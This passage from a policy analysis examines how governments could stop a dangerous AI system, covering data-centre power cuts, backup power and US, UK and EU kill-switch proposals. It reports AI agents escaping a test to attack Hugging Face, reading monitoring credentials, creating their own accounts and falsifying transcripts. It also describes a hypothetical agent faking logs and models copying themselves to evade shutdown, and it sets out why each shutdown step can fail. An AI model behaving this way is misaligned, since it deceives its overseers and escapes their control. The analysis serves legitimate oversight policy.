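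They have good reason to worry, because the European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside its borders, according to its own institutions. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strict standard of European control. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and work with like-minded countries instead of trying to match the American models.

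Most of these politicians were afraid of losing access. Dependence on American servers also means that other governments can't shut down a model worldwide on their own, a problem that got much less attention. If the British government had discovered a serious danger in Fable 5, it could have ordered people in Britain to stop using the model, but it would have had to persuade Anthropic or Washington to stop it everywhere.

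### If Anthropic had refused, or had published the weights

The shutdown was fast largely because Anthropic was willing to obey. The company disagreed with the order, but it had filed to go public, it faced possible prosecution, and its technical staff were in Washington for talks within two days. Another company could have kept its models online and asked a judge to suspend the order. It would have had respectable arguments, though judges are often reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. Whatever the judge decided, the models might have run for days or weeks longer. A company could also have met the order's exact terms by checking users' nationality and serving only Americans, but a very large number of people would still have had access to a dangerous model.

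American officials have much less power over companies based in China. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and national security, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

Although Anthropic cooperated, the order stopped only customers from using the models. Anthropic still had the weights, and it must have kept running Fable 5 during the ban, since it built the new filter in those weeks and government researchers tested it. Blocking only customers was reasonable when the fear was that outsiders would misuse the model. It would not have helped against OpenAI's agents, which were running inside OpenAI.

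The order would have had almost no effect on a model with published weights, because nobody can recall them. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people in dozens of countries could have copied them before Lutnick wrote his letter. They could also have removed the safeguards, and Anthropic could not have installed its new filter on their copies.

Kimi K2.7 is a real example of this. Its Chinese developer publishes the weights, and in Anthropic's tests it matched the results that had alarmed the White House. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models of this kind had the same capability. The order did nothing about these models, and it gave foreign companies that want to be sure of keeping their AI systems a new reason to use them, because no government can withdraw them.

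## Cutting the power to a data centre

Every copy of a model runs on chips that need electricity, so cutting the power might stop an AI system without the developer's help, even after somebody has published its weights. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

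### Six steps, with the grid last

The white paper sets out six escalating steps for stopping a system. Cutting off the electricity comes last because it costs the most and is the least precise.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
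| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
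| 5 | Force others to cut the site's network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the site's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

OpenAI and Anthropic never had to go beyond the first three steps, because both could stop their own systems and were eventually willing to. Officials would need the sixth step only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why that might happen. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The system may have used the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible may not agree in time that they have lost control.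 All four are very unlikely to happen at once by chance, but Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause them deliberately, for example by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown. OpenAI's agents took a small step in this direction on 19 July, when they read credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool.

### An agent on rented machines

If a catastrophe threatened the whole country, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with what they call a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable machines, but no developer can shut it down.

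In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from a leading developer and trains it further for commercial hacking work. It runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where the building's owner rents out space and power. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

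Parts of this have already happened, since OpenAI's agents also created accounts for themselves and falsified some of their transcripts. In the example, however, the developer can't switch off the agent, so Lutnick's method of sending the developer a letter would fail.

The white paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on the site, and uncertainty about which laws apply and which institution should act.

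Finding the machines is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. An agent may also be spread over more than one place. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent consists of a language model and a "harness", a small program that directs the model and gives it a memory. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another's. Cutting the power to the building where the model runs would not stop a harness running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than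 people can detect it and issue an order.

The legal uncertainty begins with how the United States divides responsibility for electricity. Federal regulators and regional grid operators govern the wholesale side, while states largely oversee retail prices and local distribution, according to *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, a War on the Rocks analysis of who pays for new power lines. These bodies mostly deal with prices and reliability. An official who wanted to disconnect one customer because of what its computers were doing would have to work out which body could order it, and under which law.

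If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic way to get a shutdown. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". A judge could order the data centre's operator to switch off the machines, but first somebody would have to find the right building, collect evidence and bring a case. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The criticism is relevant to several shutdown bills now before Congress.

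Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, sounds much more confident. He told USA Today that stopping an AI system in a single building "could be trivially easy", because someone could pull the plug or block its internet access. Vermeer was describing the physical act, which is easy for anyone who controls the building, while the Brown paper is about a government forcing unwilling companies to carry it out, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

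Most operators would probably switch the machines off themselves. If the FBI told an operator that a customer's machines were breaking into hospitals, the operator would have strong commercial and legal reasons to shut them down, and the problem would end at the fourth step. A forced power cut is therefore both necessary and effective in fairly few cases, those where the operator refuses or can't be reached and the agent stays where it is. An operator is more likely to refuse when the AI company owns the data centre or when the site is valuable to the government.

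In a court case over a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the American government argued against limiting the site's electricity. According to Lawfare, the government said that a limit would undercut critical military capabilities, and pointed to the thousands of targets that American forces had been able to attack during the war in Iran. Although the case was not about a rogue system, officials who have told a judge that a data centre is important to the armed forces will find it harder to order its disconnection later.

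### How a data centre runs without the grid

If the officials find the building and a judge grants the order, the utility can cut off the site's grid supply. The computers will almost certainly keep running, because data centres have backup power for grid outages.

*Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grid, describes how data centres switch to backup power. When the grid voltage drops, batteries take over instantly. They are meant only to cover a brief disturbance or to give the diesel generators time to start, which usually takes no more than a few minutes. The generators then supply the site for as long as they have fuel. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. The switch is automatic, so it happens whether or not anybody at the site knows why the grid power has gone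 out.

If its grid supply were cut, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts would need 100,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity every hour from its diesel generators. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40 per cent of that, or 4 kilowatt-hours, into electricity. The site would therefore burn about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day. If its tanks held 1.2 million litres, it could run for about 48 hours. After that, it would need about 20 road tankers a day, each carrying 30,000 litres.

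The tanks would last 48 hours with every machine on, but about 20 days if the site shut down enough machines to cut its load to a tenth. An agent like the one in the Brown example would need only a small share of a large data centre, so whoever controlled the site could switch off other customers' machines and keep the agent running for weeks.

Police could also turn back the tankers that come to refuel the generators, if some law allowed it. But that opportunity comes only when the tanks are nearly empty, and two days is a long time to leave such a system running, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

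Backup equipment sometimes fails. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, which draws on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists, reports that rapid swings in AI's electricity use are wearing out batteries and generators much sooner than expected. One specialist said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks. A forced power cut might therefore succeed because a generator broke down, but officials could not plan on that.

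More and more data centres also have their own power plants. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) describes how on-site generation is moving from backup to permanent supply. Heatmap, an American energy news site, reports that local officials in Wyoming have approved Project Jade, a data centre complex that will start at 1.8 gigawatts and could grow to 10, with gas turbines next door to power it. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines for on-site power, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The same article cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centres may need to get up to 58 per cent of their power from alternative sources to keep expanding at the present rate without taking more from the grid.

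Disconnecting a site like this from the grid would achieve little or nothing. Officials would have to deal with whoever owns the turbines or supplies the gas. At Project Jade these are different companies from the data centre's developer. That might help, because a power company has less reason than an AI company to protect the machines inside, but it also gives officials another party to identify and persuade in an emergency. Diesel could become part of the everyday supply too. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026) warn of this in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use*, mainly because of the noise and pollution. They work for an energy storage company that would gain from a move away from diesel, but if they are right, more sites will receive routine fuel deliveries.

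### What happened when Virginia's data centres left the grid

Data centres have already lost or left the grid by accident. Colgan and colleagues write that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events. They don't name the events in their summary, but northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres, has had three such events since July 2024. The first of these is probably one of the two, because NERC reviewed it.

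At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to switch the line back on, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. NERC found that about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, dropped off the grid during those 82 seconds. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*, 60 data centres were involved.

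These sites' own protective systems, not the utility, had switched them to backup power. Many data centres disconnect from the grid after a set number of disturbances, typically three within a minute, and stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at the third fault and did not return for hours.

A similar event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington DC, puts its size at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 megawatts in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. PJM's largest such event so far came on 22 July 2026, after part of a power line pulled loose. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a PJM presentation with preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion, reports that about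 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, nearly 4 per cent of all demand on PJM's grid at that moment. The data centres switched in two waves, because the first wave raised the grid's voltage and this caused more of them to switch. They returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

If a government had ordered Dominion to disconnect the same 60 data centres that evening in 2024, the result would have been much the same. The grid would have lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and the computers would have kept running for hours. This is the strongest evidence for the Brown paper's negative assessment of the sixth step, and it doesn't depend on how clever the AI system is.

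The events also show that disconnecting many sites at once can endanger other people's electricity supply. When a lot of demand disappears suddenly, power stations produce more than is needed, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres, and that reconnecting them all in an uncontrolled way could also cause problems. In 2026 PJM had to reduce generation quickly and took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limits. An order covering a whole region would therefore have to take effect in stages, but a single 100-megawatt site is too small to cause this problem.

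Officials who knew roughly where an agent was running, but could not identify the building, might be tempted to order a power cut across the region. The disruption would be enormous. Dominion says that northern Virginia's two clusters of data centres process 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic, a claim that is hard to verify and may well be too high. Even a much smaller share would include a great many services unrelated to the agent.

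New federal rules may make the large sites easier to find. On 16 July 2026, six days before the biggest of the three events, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for such sites by 31 December. Until now, data centres have not had to register with NERC. According to Wharton, NERC's draft rules would require registration by the owners and operators of sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to high-voltage lines. Officials would then know whom to call about large sites, but smaller sites, which could easily run an agent, would not be on the register.

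Otherwise, regulators want data centres to stay connected to the grid, rather than a power to shut them down. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained after the 2026 event that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" during such a minor fault. NERC expects to require them to stay connected through short disturbances, probably from 2027. This should prevent accidents like the ones in Virginia, but data centres will still have their batteries and generators if somebody cuts the supply on purpose.

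### The Texas law on large electricity users

Texas already has a law for cutting off data centres. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must be ready for the utility to disconnect them when a power shortage forces it to cut off some customers. In an emergency, the state's grid operator can also tell large users with backup generators to run them or reduce their demand. Lawmakers wanted to protect households from blackouts like those of February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity.

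This power would be of little use against a rogue AI, although it resembles the missing power described in the Brown paper. The law depends on a shortage of electricity, so it gives officials no reason to act if an agent attacks hospitals when electricity is plentiful. It also doesn't cover sites below 75 megawatts. Even at larger sites, a data centre can do everything the grid needs by switching to its generators, while all its computers keep running.

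Federal policy has the same aim. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents would have enough electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In March, seven large technology companies had accepted a legally non-binding White House pledge on electricity costs. According to Mondaq's *The New Political Economy Of Data Center Power*, they promised to make their backup generation available to the grid in emergencies where feasible.

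These policies make sense for the grid, but they reward data centres for being able to run without it. The better they work, the less effective it becomes to stop an AI system by disconnecting its data centre from the grid. A fairly simple remedy, at least on paper, is to send the shutdown order to the data centre's operator and have it cover every source of electricity, including batteries, generators and any power plant next door. The Texas law could be a useful starting point, because it forces grid companies and data centres to prepare for a disconnection. But an order to switch off the machines themselves would need a different legal basis, and someone would have to check that the operator had obeyed.

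### Shutting down the internet

Cutting the power to one data centre would not help if copies of a dangerous system were running all over the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme responses to that situation. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion can produce and which damages electronics over a very large area. The other two are shutting down the global internet and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

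The first two would do immense harm even if they worked. A pulse strong enough to disable the rogue system's computers would also damage the power grids and electronics that keep hospitals and water supplies running. Shutting down the internet would cut people across the world off from payments, communications and much of their trade. The third would mean trusting one powerful AI system to defeat another.

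Shutting down the internet probably would not work. In *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article that discusses the RAND paper, Keating (2026) explains that it would be difficult to take down all the servers that direct internet traffic before the AI could respond. Destroying the undersea cables, which carry 97 per cent of international traffic, is not feasible either, because there are too many cables and too many other routes. Nguyen told USA Today that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works against an agent whose harness could be anywhere, so if Keating is right, nobody can guarantee that a kill switch would stop such an agent.

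## Laws that would let a government order a shutdown

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain is publicly known to have a law written for stopping a dangerous AI system. American officials had to use an export rule against Fable 5. Legislators in both countries proposed dedicated shutdown powers during 2026, and the European Union already has a similar power for the largest models.

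The American and British proposals differ most in who would receive the shutdown order. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, would direct it to the company that offers the model. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a proposed amendment to a cyber security bill, would direct it to the operator of the data centre where the model runs.

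| | American bill | British amendment | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A Secretary of State | The European Commission |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped cause a breach or failure of computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk | The Commission finds a measure necessary, for example because of a serious risk |
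| Who must obey | Large developers that offer their models to others | Data centre operators | Companies that supply such models in the EU |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days | To the High Court, if officials step in themselves | To the EU's courts |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | A criminal offence, with no amount set | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

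### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The sponsors used the attack to promote the bill, but they can't have drafted it in response, because the copy on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

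The bill would apply to few companies. It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

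The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and on a literal reading the law would not have applied to it before 2027. The Next Web reads the test more loosely, as counting revenue from AI in general. Homeland Security could clarify the test in its first rules, and it should, because people know least about a model when it has just come out.

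Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, to cut off one account or all users, and to shut the system down. The company would carry out each order itself. Officials would not get their own kill switch or access to the developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

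- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission

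Only the second item requires the conduct to cause harm. An agent that hid a single action from its monitor could trigger an order even if it did nothing else wrong. Officials could act before anyone died, which is sensible, but they would have a lot of discretion, because AI systems quite often do small things that nobody intended.

An order would have to be proportionate. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider graduated measures, from slowing the model down to disabling one capability, suspending the model or shutting it down fully. It must also consider moving whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would not have to try the milder measures first. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check.

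An appeal would not suspend the order. If the Secretary failed to answer the company's request for reconsideration within five days, the request would count as refused. The Secretary would have to report every order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no limit on how long an order may last.

A company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A developer that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would ruin it. A developer that earned $10 billion a year would take in about $27 million a day, more than the maximum fine. To make a company of that size comply, the government would probably need a court injunction, which the bill allows it to seek.

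### Why the attack on Hugging Face might not have counted

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors named two recent cases, the attack on Hugging Face and the export-control order against Anthropic. They claimed that the bill addressed the problems in both, but its definitions make this doubtful.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons the bill might not apply to the Hugging Face case. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had never released the research model that carried out most of the attack. Lieu's office mentioned only GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell but which played the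 smaller part.

The agents created administrator accounts for themselves and falsified some of their transcripts, so the attack would have met several of the bill's definitions if the bill did not exclude tests. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. It could add that its agents had no goal of their own. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that by most accounts the system was directed to do something and did it. It would be hard to predict how a court would rule, but officials in an emergency need to know within hours whether they may act.

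The exclusion is useful because developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to find and correct it, and a duty to report every instance would burden the most careful companies. But the exclusion could end when a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. That would protect honest testing while still applying the reporting duty to what happened to Hugging Face.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal might count more easily, since that agent was looking up public spending rather than taking a hacking test. If it did count, the bill would have required OpenAI to report it to Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but would not have required anyone to tell Australia. OpenAI told the Australian government about four weeks after recording the breach, so American officials would have been told roughly two weeks before Australia was.

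The bill also would not clearly have authorised the action against Fable 5. The Secretary may act only after an incident, and as far as is publicly known, the model had not harmed anyone or resisted a shutdown. The bill refers to credible risk only in its rules on what switches companies must build, although Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". An administration that wanted to act on a risk alone would probably send another export-control letter, since the bill leaves that power in place.

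### California's vetoed bill and the Senate's emergency button

California nearly adopted a shutdown law in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely before they started training it, if the training cost more than $100 million. Unlike Lieu's bill, SB 1047 covered unreleased models. Companies that operate large computing clusters would also have needed a way to switch off a customer's machines, which would help stop an agent running on rented computers. Developers would not have needed to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and state officials would have had to go to court to enforce the law.

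Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

US Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that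 analyses prescriptions, and suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that he said lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts" and called his bill imperfect but necessary.

Kennedy's bill would have made little difference to OpenAI in July, because the company could already stop its agents and the bill would have let its staff decide whether to do so.

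Congress can still consider both federal bills. Sabah's *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısı talebi reddedildi* notes that Kennedy can bring his back through other procedures. However, the Trump administration prefers encouraging innovation to new rules that would slow AI development. By 5 October the House bill's co-sponsors included two Republicans and nine Democrats, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation-tracking site. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and there has been no public sign of a vote since.

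Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the "lame duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

### Britain's last-resort powers

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security rules to data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise sites of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. The draft American rules on registering data centres start at 50 megawatts, so British officials would know about much smaller sites.

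In May 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers make regulations that would allow a Secretary of State to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported him, along with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. The Secretary of State could act on a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, but only if AI had already contributed to a breach or failure of a computer network.

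The amendment is most useful on preparation. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The Brown researchers complained that shutdown proposals neglect how anyone would carry out the decision, a gap this amendment largely fills. Backup power would also matter less, because the order would go to the operator.

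Sobel's text has safeguards that the American bill lacks. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials closed a site themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

The amendment also has gaps. The criminal offence covers operators who fail to prepare for a shutdown, but does not clearly cover those who prepare properly and then disobey the order. The amendment also applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the country or to providers of essential services. A minister therefore could not use the power against a secret research model until somebody released it, although Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the power would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

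The government did not endorse the amendment, and by early June the House of Commons had not considered it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords. The government rejected it on 11 September, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of AI as a whole, but Sobel's amendment would have let a minister switch off a single system.

Ministers were willing to take other powers. In August they proposed new measures for essential services. These could include a ban on buying from risky suppliers, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). By the autumn the government had proposed 64 amendments to its own bill, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. The government rejected a proposal for a single cyber security regulator.

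On 19 October the UK government added an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment's stated purpose is to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describing a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such inspections could help officials notice a danger sooner, but neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown.

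The details will depend on secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Even if Parliament passes the bill soon, ministers will have to wait to use the new powers. There is no public sign that they have accepted either version of the kill switch.

### The stop button in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with stopping AI systems in two places. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for credit. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them, disregard their output and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state, since a machine that freezes can be dangerous. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

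This button is for the organisation using the system, not for a government. No one has to provide it yet. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by European safety laws.

The Commission's own powers concern general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of task. It can evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, equal to 30 days of the highest American fine.

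These powers have applied since August 2026, but they suit a dispute lasting months better than an emergency, because the Commission would normally gather documents and talk to the company first. A withdrawal would also leave the model running outside Europe. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's research model either. None of the three texts clearly covers a dangerous model that its developer has not released, even though the most serious known case began with such a model.

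### The arguments against a shutdown power

Many critics fear that governments would misuse the power. Thierer thinks the American bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* cites, as a reason for distrust, a federal judge's finding that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would set off and when it would be justified.

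The sponsors reply that the government has already shut down a model without such a law. Lieu's office said the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" and promised a clear authority and process. After the June order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

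On this point the sponsors have the better argument, because a law with defined triggers and a way to challenge orders in court is safer than a secret letter. But their bill gives the Secretary too much discretion, because its definition of a loss of control is very broad and an order could last indefinitely. If every order expired after two weeks unless a judge extended it, officials could still act at once but would find it much harder to use a shutdown to punish a company they disliked.

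A second worry is that the bill would create a false sense of security. Thierer expects companies to meet only the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety. Semafor notes that clever models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. Supporters cite much the same evidence in favour of the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, said that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

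A legal duty can make companies prepare for simpler failures, like the one at Knight Capital, but it can't guarantee that a switch will work against a system designed to evade it. The American bill should also require regular drills, as Sobel's amendment does. Otherwise a company might not discover that its switch doesn't work until it receives its first shutdown order.

In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that a compulsory switch would itself cause a disaster. They open with a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An attacker who gained control of a switch could also turn off a service that millions of people use. The American bill limits this danger by leaving each developer in control of its own switch. A secure line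 from a British minister to every large data centre would need much stronger protection.

Models that run abroad are a problem for every national law. If a minister closed a British data centre, the same model could keep answering British users from servers in another country. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Miotti argues that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats within its territory. He is right about threats physically in Britain, but many of the systems British people use run abroad. The American government is better placed because several leading developers are based in the United States, but it would still struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets.

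Critics and sponsors also disagree about how much the bill would burden industry. Reason compares it with the years of approvals and paperwork that, in its view, held back commercial drones in the United States. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", arguing that customers will trust systems that somebody can stop. The largest developers already have most of the necessary tools, so keeping a switch would probably cost them far less than having to use it.

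Customers would bear much of that second cost. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep operating if a model they rely on went offline, and Paul's question about prescriptions reflects the same concern. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and developers might have to move customers to an earlier version of a model. But the bill's duties fall on the AI companies, so a hospital or a bank would not be required to have a way of working without the model.

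## Managing without the system: hospitals, computer outages and fallback plans

Operational dependence on a single AI model builds up through decisions that each make sense at the time, though few hospitals would plan it. Each decision makes a later order to stop using the model harder to carry out.

### How an organisation comes to depend on AI

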